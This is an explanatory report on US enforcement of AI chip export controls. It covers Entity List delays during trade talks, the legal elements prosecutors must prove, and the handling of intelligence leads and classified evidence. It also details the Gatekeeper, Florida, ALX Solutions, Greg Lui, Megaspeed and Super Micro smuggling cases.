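That reply is a better reason for withholding the intercepted message than for withholding everything. BIS could often give an unclassified summary, with details such as the approximate dates and type of goods, without revealing how it learned them. In the Sophgo case, newspapers had already reported the matching chip, so mentioning the match would have revealed little. The consequences of being listed can also be severe enough to deserve an explanation, since a data-centre company that can't buy chips may have to close.

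### Listings and trade talks

BIS made 143 additions to the Entity List between March and October 2025, according to figures in Miller & Chevalier's review. The freeze that followed began around the time of the talks that led to the suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

The suspension has a documented link to the talks. The evidence on individual listings is weaker, because no public record shows that the committee approved a Chinese company and then held back the notice. Miller & Chevalier attribute BIS's slower pace in this period partly to staff turnover and a long government shutdown. But BIS made no additions for months after the shutdown ended, so diplomacy is hard to rule out as a cause.

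A delay for diplomatic reasons can be proper. The legal test covers foreign policy as well as national security, and the President can decide a disputed listing. American manufacturers need Chinese rare earths, so suspending the Affiliates Rule to get them may have been a good bargain. BIS can also send confidential letters to sellers while it holds back a public listing.

The harm from delaying a listing depends on what the unlisted companies buy in the meantime. A listing that comes six months late does nothing about servers that have already reached Shenzhen, and confidential letters restrict only the sellers who receive them. BIS listed Megaspeed and the six other companies while the talks with China continued, but all seven entries were for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, so they do not show whether BIS would now list a company in China itself.

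## From lead to conviction: the chip-smuggling prosecutions

An Entity List entry can stop a company from buying chips, but to send someone to prison, prosecutors have to convince a jury that a particular person broke the law, using evidence that the defendant can see and dispute. Four AI chip cases that the Justice Department has announced since August 2025 show how investigators build such a case. Operation Gatekeeper has led to two guilty pleas, and the case against ALX Solutions has probably led to a prison sentence. The claims below about the other defendants are allegations from indictments, which a grand jury approves, or from criminal complaints, which rest on an agent's sworn statement.

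### What prosecutors must prove

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes it a crime to violate the EAR wilfully. Prosecutors must show that the defendant exported controlled goods without the necessary licence, or attempted or conspired to do so, and knew that this was unlawful. An individual faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* lists this maximum for one Gatekeeper defendant.

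Prosecutors can usually establish from records whether the goods needed a licence and whether anyone had one. A BIS engineer can testify about the licence requirement, and the bureau can search its files for an application.

Wilfulness is harder to prove. In *Bryan v. United States*, a 1998 case about unlicensed gun sales, the Supreme Court held that a defendant must have known the conduct was unlawful, but need not have known which law it broke. Courts have generally applied the same test to exports, so prosecutors don't have to prove that a smuggler had heard of classification 3A090. But a trader who honestly believed that a sale to Malaysia needed no licence is not guilty of this crime, even if the belief was careless. BIS could still fine the trader.

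A jury may also treat a defendant as knowing a fact if the defendant believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

People rarely write down that they intend to break the law, so prosecutors often infer intent from lies. A jury will wonder why someone labelled a crate of H100s "computer parts". The defence may answer that a freight agent filled in the form, or that the sender wanted to hide valuable cargo from thieves, but these explanations become less convincing with each false label.

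Prosecutors often add other charges, partly because some are easier to prove:

| Charge | State of mind that prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Violating the Export Control Reform Act, or conspiring to | Knew that the conduct was unlawful | 20 years |
| Smuggling goods out of the United States | Acted fraudulently, or knew that the export was illegal | 10 years |
| Money laundering by moving funds across the border | Intended the money to promote a crime such as smuggling | 20 years |
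| General federal conspiracy | Joined an agreement and intended the crime | 5 years |

The money-laundering charge suits chip cases because it covers clean money sent into the United States to pay for a crime. If a buyer in Shenzhen wires $1 million to a front company in Texas for illegal exports, the transfer itself can be an offence.

The maximum terms are a poor guide to likely sentences. Judges start from advisory guidelines, which suggest 63 to 78 months for a first offender who evaded national security controls. They then adjust for factors such as a guilty plea or help to investigators.

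### Turning a secret lead into evidence

Suppose an informant in Shenzhen tells the CIA that a company in Los Angeles is sending H100s to the city through Penang. The CIA might give BIS the company's name on condition that agents use it only as a lead. The agents could then investigate the company, but they couldn't quote the informant when asking a judge for a search warrant.

The agents have to rebuild the case from other sources. They can search the company's export declarations without alerting anyone, then subpoena the seller's invoices and the bank's records. Federal officers can generally open outbound cargo at a port without a warrant. If a crate labeled as ordinary parts holds H100s, the agents may have enough for a warrant to search the office and seize the phones.

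Prosecutors can use each record in court without calling the informant to testify. A bank employee, for example, can certify that a transfer record is genuine. Records held abroad are slower to get because prosecutors usually need help from the foreign government, which may refuse. Chinese banks and buyers are mostly beyond the reach of US prosecutors, so these cases depend on what investigators can find in the United States.

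Court papers written this way may not show how a case began. The affidavit against ALX Solutions, for example, relies on export records, business records, payments and seized phones. It could read the same whether the investigation started with a customs officer opening a box or with an intercepted call.

Critics call the practice "parallel construction" and object that it can conceal illegal surveillance. A court might exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but a defendant who doesn't know about the search can't ask for that. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers much of the intelligence surveillance inside the United States, partly deals with this by requiring prosecutors to notify a defendant before using evidence "obtained or derived from" electronic surveillance under the act. No comparable statute requires notice of material that agencies collect abroad under presidential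 authority alone.

Prosecutors can reply that a bank transfer is just as genuine no matter how the agents learned to look for it. That is a good argument about the defendant's guilt, but it doesn't show whether the government obeyed the law.

Secret material can also help the defence. For example, an intercepted call in which a Malaysian buyer boasts about deceiving an American seller would support the seller's claim of innocence. The Constitution requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the defence, so they may ask the intelligence agencies to search their files before bringing charges.

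### When secrets matter at trial

Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980, largely to deal with "graymail", in which a defendant threatens to reveal secrets in court unless the government drops the case. The Act moves disputes over such secrets to closed hearings before the trial.

Prosecutors can show a classified document to the judge without the defence present, and ask to delete parts of it, give the defence a summary instead, or admit the facts the document would tend to prove. If the defence wants to use classified information at trial, it must give notice, and the judge decides what is relevant and admissible. The government can then offer a substitute, which the judge should accept only if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability" to make a defence.

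For the boastful buyer, prosecutors might offer a statement that he told an associate he had misled the seller. This could be enough for the defence without revealing how anyone heard the call. But if the buyer had told only one person, the statement might reveal the source. If the judge rejects every substitute the government will offer, the Attorney General can still block disclosure, but the judge may then dismiss the charges or exclude a witness's testimony.

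The Act does not allow a jury to convict on evidence the defendant never sees. It also does not remove the risk to an intelligence agency that shares a report, because nobody can be sure in advance what a judge will accept. A case made entirely from invoices, bank records and phones is safer for the agency. The Justice Department's announcements of Gatekeeper, the Florida indictment and the ALX complaint mention neither the Act nor any intelligence source.

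### Keeping agencies out of each other's way

BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations can all investigate the same smuggler, and one agency can easily ruin another's case. If a Homeland Security agent questions a freight company the day before an undercover BIS agent is due to meet its owner, the owner may cancel the meeting and wipe his phone.

The Export Enforcement Coordination Center (E2C2), which President Obama created by executive order in 2010, is supposed to prevent this. It is part of the Department of Homeland Security and includes a liaison from the intelligence community. Agencies submit the names of the people and companies they are investigating, and the centre checks for overlaps, which officials call "deconfliction". Like any search by name, this check can miss an overlap if, for example, the FBI knows a ring by its shell company and BIS knows it by its freight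 agent.

The Justice Department's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section in Washington offers a second check because it can see cases in several parts of the country. Its lawyers worked with local prosecutors on Gatekeeper, the Florida case and ALX.

Coordination is harder when the agencies want different things. An intelligence agency may want to keep listening to a smuggler whom the FBI wants to arrest. BIS may want to detain a shipment that investigators would rather follow to the next warehouse. Waiting can reveal more of the smuggling ring, but chips that leave in the meantime may never be recovered.

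### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from Missouri City, Texas, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Hsu and others exported or attempted to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. KEDT (2025) reported that Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources" and described Hsu's conviction as the first in an AI diversion case.

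The Wire China traced the deals through court papers. In October 2024, Hao Global paid the computer maker Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the boards were for an American user, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

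The lie worked because a sale within the United States normally needs no export licence. The court papers contain no sign that Lenovo took part, and the company says that Hsu falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, still asks whether Lenovo should have checked more carefully, which is a fair question given that the customer had almost no assets and placed a $10.8 million order.

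The second deal was larger. Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards, which carried 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s and cost $55.6 million. Matching sums like these can connect a foreign buyer to an order placed in someone else's name. This time Hsu told Lenovo that the user was an AI company in Thailand.

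Fortune Global may itself have been hiding another company. On paper, Wang Lei is its sole owner, but The Wire China found that someone had registered its website with an email address from Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen. One supplier had also described Fortune Global as a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings.

BIS agents detained the first 32 boards of the second order in Atlanta in February. The shipping information was incorrect and misclassified the goods, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, which drew on the court documents. The public accounts do not explain why agents examined that shipment.

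The detention also alerted Hsu, who switched to a group of warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, who owned a small IT company in the city, directed the work there through a group chat. Workers covered Nvidia's labels with stickers for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and one told investigators that they were paid in cash. Investigators identified five shipments through the warehouses. The export papers described the chips as "adapters" bound for Canada, and from there they probably went on to China. Another supplier, a Massachusetts vendor, twice sent pallets to the New Jersey warehouse.

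In early May 2025 agents "received information" that pallets of Nvidia chips in that warehouse were bound for China. Grunewald says someone reported it "out of the goodness of their heart", but The Wire China found it unclear who had tipped off the agents. The complaint's wording would fit a warehouse worker, another agency or an intercepted message.

BIS sent in an undercover agent two days later, then removed the chips without revealing that the government had them. The ring thought thieves had taken the chips. On 20 May someone connected with Fortune Global offered the agent $1 million for their return, on condition that a team could inspect them first.

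Benlin Yuan allegedly organised that team. He was co-chief executive of Asiacom Americas, the Virginia subsidiary of a Chinese data-centre company. On 27 May agents watched on surveillance cameras as the inspectors opened the boxes and compared the contents with photographs of chips carrying Nvidia labels. An affiliate of the ring then wired the $1 million to a government-controlled account. When three lorries came for the chips the next day, BIS formally detained the goods.

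The ruse gave prosecutors evidence they were unlikely to find in shipping records. Yuan allegedly agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China, and discussed inventing a story to get detained equipment released. If the jury accepts this, it is strong evidence that he knew the exports were illegal. He might argue that he was helping a business partner recover equipment that the ring believed had been stolen. A message in the group chat described Fortune Global as a "best friend" of Asiacom's parent company.

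The case involves two separate sums of more than $50 million: the wire transfers that Hsu and Hao Global received from China, and the Nvidia products and cash that the government seized. The $160 million total includes attempted exports. The Wire China describes it as roughly the price of the 7,000 or more chips that Hsu initially agreed to buy. The two Lenovo orders described above come to about $66 million, and at least part of the second never left the country.

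Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. Public accounts do not give the sentence. Covering Katy News reported that he had agreed to cooperate and might receive a shorter term. It also reported that the export charge carried a maximum of five years, which means it was not the 20-year offence under the Export Control Reform Act. Gong is charged with conspiring to smuggle goods and faces up to ten years, while Yuan faces up to 20. Both pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston in March 2026.

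The court papers stayed sealed until 8 December 2025, about two months after Hsu's plea. Agents arrested Yuan on 28 November and Gong on 3 December, so the secrecy probably helped keep them from fleeing or destroying evidence.

On the day of the unsealing, President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council official, told CyberScoop that prosecutors still have to enforce the law as it stood when the chips were exported. But the policy change may make it harder to persuade a jury that the chips were dangerous.

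### The Florida property company

Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used their company in Tampa, Florida, Janford Realtor, to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal. The indictment, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), also names Brian Raymond and Jing Chen. Raymond allegedly supplied chips through his Alabama electronics company. According to Tom's Hardware, Chen's role was to arrange delivery and payment on the Chinese side.

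The alleged conspiracy began in September 2023 and covered four exports. The first two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped the other two, which involved 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s.

The four allegedly created fake contracts, falsified paperwork and lied about where the chips were going. They received more than $3.89 million by wire from China. The indictment describes this money as funding for the scheme, though some press accounts treat it as the value of the smuggled equipment. It comes to about $9,700 for each of the 400 A100s, so it may have paid for little beyond the shipments that got through.

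Ho faces 18 counts, including five under the Export Control Reform Act, three for smuggling and ten for money laundering. The maximum sentences add up to 330 years, though a judge is unlikely to impose that much. The total is so high because prosecutors can charge each export and each money transfer as a separate crime. Raymond faces 12 counts, and Li and Chen face four each.

Agents arrested all four defendants in November 2025. Published accounts report no plea, verdict or sentence for any of them, so the allegations remain unproved. The government is seeking to keep the 50 H200s.

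The Justice Department has not disclosed what first exposed the scheme. Agents knew about the ring before it had finished, because "law enforcement" disrupted the third and fourth exports. They could have noticed a bank report, received a tip from a seller or found something odd about the first 400 chips.

### ALX Solutions

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, two Chinese nationals living near Los Angeles, ran ALX Solutions from an office in El Monte, California. The company was founded shortly after the October 2022 controls began, and BIS now tells sellers to treat such timing as a warning sign. Agents arrested Yang in August 2025, and Geng surrendered the same day. The complaint accuses them of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China without a licence. The chips included H100s, according to court documents cited in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia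 AI chips to China*.

The evidence described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* came mainly from comparing records. ALX had sent a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones to shipping and freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of those companies had paid ALX for the goods. The payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.

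That mismatch is good evidence of diversion. If the money for 21 shipments comes from China and Hong Kong, the final buyers are probably there too. The fact that a freight company didn't pay for the goods it received proves little by itself, because it can receive goods on behalf of a customer.

The papers for the December 2024 shipment misdescribed its contents, which needed an export licence. Agents later searched the office and took both defendants' phones. According to prosecutors, the phones held messages about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to avoid American export laws. These messages could do more to prove wilfulness than all the shipping records, because they would show the defendants discussing the law they were evading.

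How the investigation started is less certain. Wccftech's *U.S. Bust Snares Duo Behind Secret GPU Pipeline Feeding China’s AI Factories* reports that a routine customs inspection exposed ALX. This is plausible but unconfirmed, and the Justice Department's announcement contains no such claim. Prosecutors know what was in the December shipment, so someone may have opened it, but they could also have worked out the contents from the seller's invoices. Even if there was an inspection, an earlier tip might have prompted it.

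One of the two defendants in the ALX case, Geng or Yang, has probably been sentenced. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China. The offence matches the ALX case, and the same US attorney's office prosecuted both, but that is not enough to be sure that the person was Geng or Yang. The status of the other defendant is also unclear.

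A year and a day is short compared with the 20-year maximum for an export violation. The extra day probably helps the prisoner, because federal inmates can earn time off for good behaviour only if their sentence is longer than a year.

### Greg Lui

Greg Lui owns Earthmade Computer in City of Industry, California. A grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026, and agents arrested him two days later on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Earthmade was not obviously a shell company. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that its website offered Super Micro servers and several Nvidia products. A reseller with an ordinary catalogue can explain buying servers more easily than a property company can.

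Lui and others allegedly used Earthmade in 2023 and 2024 to send servers to Malaysia and Singapore and then on to China. They gave the American manufacturers false documents that listed users and destinations that needed no licence. Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia, according to IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026).

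These payments would have been harder to spot than those in the ALX case. The money came from Malaysia and the goods went to Malaysia, so a bank comparing the two countries would have found no mismatch. The better clue was that shipping companies were paying for the servers. Shipping companies normally move other people's goods and would have little use for so many AI servers of their own.

The indictment describes one order in detail. In January 2024 Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list showed that the servers contained controlled chips. In March an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

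That email could be powerful evidence because it comes from inside the alleged scheme and names the real destination. But prosecutors will have to connect it to Lui, who did not write it. The order accounts for only about 2.5% of the alleged $300 million. A jury could convict Lui of conspiracy without proof of the full amount, but the total may affect the sentence and how much money the government can take.

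The published accounts do not reveal what exposed Lui or how investigators got the email. Malaysia may have shared it, or agents may have found it in someone's account. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), an FBI official thanked partners in government and the private sector for their help but did not identify the source of the first lead. The same official alleged that Lui had sold to the Chinese government, but IANS describes the buyer in the 27-server transaction only as based in China.

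Some coverage has confused Lui's arrest with another man's conviction. *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (Hart, 2026) correctly reports that Lui was indicted, but its summary mentions a "Super Micro contractor's conviction". The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Prosecutors in New York had charged him alongside Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw, who pleaded not guilty.

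Lui's case is in Los Angeles, and published accounts report no plea or verdict. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, still counted him among the people charged on 29 November. He faces up to 20 years in prison on each of two conspiracy charges and up to 10 for smuggling.

### What exposed the smugglers

Gatekeeper is the only one of the four cases with a detailed public account of how agents caught the ring, and even in that case the source of the decisive tip is unknown. Prosecutors sometimes disclose who alerted them. In a separate case against three people named Zheng, Kelly and English, the complaint credits Nvidia and Super Micro with alerting the authorities, according to The Daily Signal. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the defendants used the names of Thai companies to order 750 servers, 600 of them with controlled chips, for about $170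 million.

Prosecutors can name a company that reported a suspicious order without exposing a secret source, but they have good reason to leave out a lead that came from an intelligence agency. Counting the origins given in court papers would therefore overstate the role of sellers and port inspections and understate that of secret intelligence. Court papers may also omit a lead that came from an ordinary bank report or an informant whom prosecutors want to protect, so a missing origin does not always mean that an intelligence agency supplied the lead.

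All ten defendants in the four cases were in the United States when agents arrested them or they surrendered. Most of the foreign buyers and freight companies in the court papers are unnamed. A conviction may therefore remove the American seller but leave the buyer in Shenzhen free to look for another.

| | Gatekeeper | Florida case | ALX Solutions | Greg Lui |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front or company used | Hao Global, a Texas shell company | Janford Realtor, a supposed property company | ALX Solutions, founded soon after the controls began | Earthmade Computer, a server reseller |
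| Goods | At least $160m of H100s and H200s, including attempts | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s and ten supercomputers stopped | Tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, in at least 21 shipments | More than $300m of servers |
| Route | Singapore and Hong Kong; later Canada | Malaysia and Thailand | Singapore and Malaysia | Malaysia and Singapore |
| False paperwork | False users, "SANDKYAN" labels, chips declared as "adapters" | Fake contracts and false destinations | Misdescribed chips | False users and destinations |
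| Payments | More than $50m from China, partly through other countries | More than $3.89m from China | From Hong Kong and China, not from the listed recipients | More than $176m from two Malaysian shipping companies |
| What exposed it | Atlanta detention, then a tip of unknown origin | Not disclosed | Not disclosed officially; one press report credits a customs inspection | Not disclosed |
| Status | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty, sentences not reported; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty | Four people charged; no outcome reported | Two people charged; one probably sentenced to a year and a day | Charged; no plea or verdict reported |

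## The Megaspeed and Super Micro investigations

The investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, has been partly public, whereas Gatekeeper and the three other cases stayed secret until prosecutors were ready to announce arrests. The *New York Times* raised suspicions about Megaspeed's chip purchases in October 2025, and in November 2026 the Treasury Secretary publicly blamed the Commerce Department for not blacklisting the company. The investigation also overlaps with a prosecution in New York over servers from Super Micro, a Californian manufacturer that builds Nvidia's chips into finished machines.

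The American cases have produced one conviction, that of Ting-Wei Sun, a broker who pleaded guilty. The accusations against everyone else come from indictments, officials or the press, and no jury has heard them. As of 8 December 2026, American prosecutors had not charged Megaspeed, Nvidia or Super Micro.

### Two governments and one company

Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, according to the joint statement that the Department of Justice (2026) published on 17 November 2026. Singapore began a separate investigation in February 2025 and learned of the American one four months later. The Ministry of Home Affairs gives Singapore's account in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

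Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police had to base their case on an offence under Singaporean law. They suspected that Megaspeed and several other companies had made false declarations when buying servers. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the equipment had then gone to a destination the buyers had not declared.

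Super Micro had doubts about Megaspeed too. It put the company on a compliance hold in late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which summarizes the latest indictment and reporting by the Associated Press (AP). Singapore charged three men with fraud on 27 February, which may have prompted the hold, but the timing alone can't establish that.

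In May, BIS asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company did this because Megaspeed refused to open some boxes, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026).

BIS agents visited Megaspeed on 24 June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive, who is not related to Jensen Huang. Singapore's police questioned her the same day and impounded her passport because she lived abroad and might have left the country. The American departments call the visit an "enforcement action". Singapore calls it "voluntary", which is more accurate because BIS officers cannot search a building abroad without permission.

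Neither government's statement gives the result of the check. If the agents saw only Megaspeed's premises in Singapore, they could read its files and question its managers, but not count servers already moved to Malaysia. After the visit, the Justice Department took the lead in the criminal investigation.

### Orders through a Japanese company

Prosecutors in Manhattan allege that Super Micro's hold did not stop its servers from reaching Megaspeed. They say Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, kept working with Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman who was buying for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Sun, the broker, told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the manufacturer's compliance process. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

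A Japanese buyer attracts little suspicion, and a sale to a genuine Japanese user would normally need no licence. Greg Lui allegedly paid about $280,000 per server in January 2024. A thousand servers would cost about $280 million at that price.

Inquisitr quotes several of the messages. On 1 April 2025 Liaw thanked Shao "for bringing big business". Later that month he asked for a picture of "the beautiful boss", and Shao sent a group photograph that included Megaspeed's former chief executive. In July, after Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off, Liaw asked Shao to "quickly order 256 servers". In October he sent Shao a screenshot of a *New York Times* article about Alice Huang, with a headline about whether China was buying banned Nvidia chips, and Shao replied with a sobbing emoji.

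If the messages are genuine, they are strong evidence that Liaw knew the Japanese company was not the real buyer, but weaker evidence that he knew he was breaking export law. BIS had not blacklisted Megaspeed, and the hold was Super Micro's own policy, so Liaw could argue that he evaded his employer's rules without knowingly breaking the law. Prosecutors also need to show that he knew the servers were going on to China, or that Megaspeed was really a Chinese company. The October screenshot shows that he had seen the accusation by then, but he allegedly arranged the orders months earlier.

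### The March 2026 indictment

Prosecutors first charged Liaw in March 2026, along with Sun and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, another Super Micro official. They accused the three of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China from around 2024. A pass-through company in Southeast Asia allegedly ordered the servers in its own name and hid the Chinese customers, according to Freifeld (2026) in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* that the servers contained Nvidia's H200 and newer B200 chips.

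The pass-through company had to be able to show inspectors the servers it had supposedly kept. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent the real servers to China and set up non-working "dummy" servers in their place. The dummies were meant to pass American inspections, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

If the replicas fooled the inspectors, the inspections may have done harm as well as failing to find the diversion. A favourable grade makes a buyer look safe, so analysts may give its next order less attention than if BIS had not visited and was still uncertain about the buyer.

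A manufacturer's compliance staff are supposed to catch false buyers. The alleged conspirators also had an advantage over an outside shell company in evading these checks, because a co-founder can find out what the staff check and when they plan to visit. Super Micro said in March that the defendants had acted against its policies and that it was cooperating fully with the American investigation.

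Prosecutors in Taiwan are also investigating alleged smuggling of Nvidia servers to China. In July 2026, a court there detained two Super Micro employees and an executive of another company, Albatron, during the investigation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Super Micro says two Taiwan staff detained in probe*). The detentions are not findings of guilt.

### Sun's guilty plea

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate the export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Unlike Liaw and Chang, who were company officials, Sun was a contractor.

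Sun's plea establishes only his own guilt, and American judges normally tell juries not to treat one conspirator's plea as proof against another. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Sun could still be the most important witness at Liaw's trial, because he could explain what he and Liaw meant by their messages. The new indictment, unsealed two months after Sun's plea, describes conversations between them in detail. Sun may have helped prosecutors prepare it, but they could also have taken the details from phones. Freifeld does not mention a cooperation agreement.

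### The December indictment names Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one. It adds Shao to the case against Liaw and Chang and alleges that they diverted servers "including on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers", according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) calls this the administration's most definitive allegation yet that Megaspeed facilitated smuggling.

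Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for the servers, arranged their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who had ordered them. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to the Justice Department. The alleged customers include a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

Each defendant faces three counts of conspiracy: to violate the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Conspiracy charges suit a case in which the servers are in China and American agents can't examine them. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendants agreed to export the servers illegally, which they can do without tracing each one to its final location.

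Only Liaw, a 71-year-old American citizen, is awaiting trial. Chang, who is Taiwanese, and Shao, who is in China according to AP, are fugitives. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so Shao will probably face a jury only if he leaves China.

Megaspeed is named in the indictment but is not a defendant. Under American law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee or agent commits in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. To convict Megaspeed on the evidence described so far, prosecutors would have to show that Shao was its agent and not just a supplier who lied to both sides. The prosecutors refer several times to an "Owner-1" who appears to be Alice Huang, but they do not name her or accuse her of wrongdoing. AP reports that the criminal investigation of Megaspeed continues.

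Megaspeed has consistently denied wrongdoing, calling itself a "legitimate and lawful business" and saying that the reports about it lack verifiable evidence. It has opened an internal inquiry, and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that it has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips. An audit could support the denial if independent inspectors matched every serial number to a working machine. Jensen Huang told lawmakers in early December that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips. Neither AFP's nor Oreskovic's report on the charges includes a response from the Chinese government.

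The size of the alleged diversion is also unsettled. The technology news site *The Information* reported that Megaspeed and a Malaysian subsidiary had shipped at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China over two years (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). That is three times the $2.5 billion in the March indictment, which covers a scheme that may overlap only partly with Megaspeed's business. No prosecutor has adopted the higher figure in the charges made public so far.

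### Reported warnings about Chinese intelligence

*Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the United States has identified Alice Huang as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Oreskovic more cautiously describes this as the belief of some American officials. On the day prosecutors unsealed the new indictment, the *New York Times* reported, citing American intelligence sources, that several Megaspeed executives had been in direct contact with a Chinese spy agency.

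Unnamed officials made these claims, and no charge against Megaspeed's former chief is based on them. Contact with a spy agency can range from taking its orders to answering questions that a Chinese executive could hardly refuse. Singapore's police investigated her over the server declarations, not for espionage.

The suspicion became a counter-intelligence problem for Nvidia because Jensen Huang had an affair with her. He told senators that he continued the relationship after Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed and after he learned that Singapore had detained her, though Singapore says the police took her passport. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

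Who in the government received the warnings, and when, matters more for export enforcement. Neither Oreskovic nor Lotz identifies the recipients or dates the warnings. If intelligence officers suspected a link in 2025 and never told BIS, the case would be an example of the poor information-sharing Chung describes. If BIS had the warning and still did not list the company, a better supply of intelligence would have made no difference. The public evidence is consistent with both possibilities.

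### Singapore's requests for help

To prove that a declaration was false, Singapore's police needed records from the country the servers came from and the country where they ended up. Super Micro could supply some of the records from the country of origin. It gave only "limited cooperation", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs, so police and prosecutors asked American authorities on 7 July 2025 to help secure more. From September they repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. By November 2026 they had received "limited information or assistance" about the company.

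In February 2026 the police concluded that they lacked the evidence to charge Alice Huang over the declarations. They found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. She received a stern warning and a ban on returning for giving them that information. On 26 February they gave back her passport, and she left the same day. American prosecutors announced the first Super Micro indictment the following month.

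The record is too thin to conclude that American silence let a suspect go. Singapore has not claimed that Super Micro's files would have proved her guilt, and its statement does not mention any American request to keep her there. Washington may not have had a charge that could support such a request.

The Justice Department declined to add anything when Garekar asked about Singapore's complaint, and the FBI did not reply. American investigators may have had a good reason to hold back in 2025, because if they already suspected Liaw, pressing Super Micro for records on Singapore's behalf could have alerted him. Federal rules also restrict what prosecutors may disclose from a grand jury investigation, although a judge can allow disclosure to help a foreign criminal inquiry. Alerting Liaw was much less of a concern once the charges were public in March 2026, yet Singapore was still complaining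 eight months later.

Super Micro's claim of full cooperation referred to the American investigation, so it does not contradict Singapore's complaint. A company investigated by two countries will naturally give priority to the country that can prosecute its executives.

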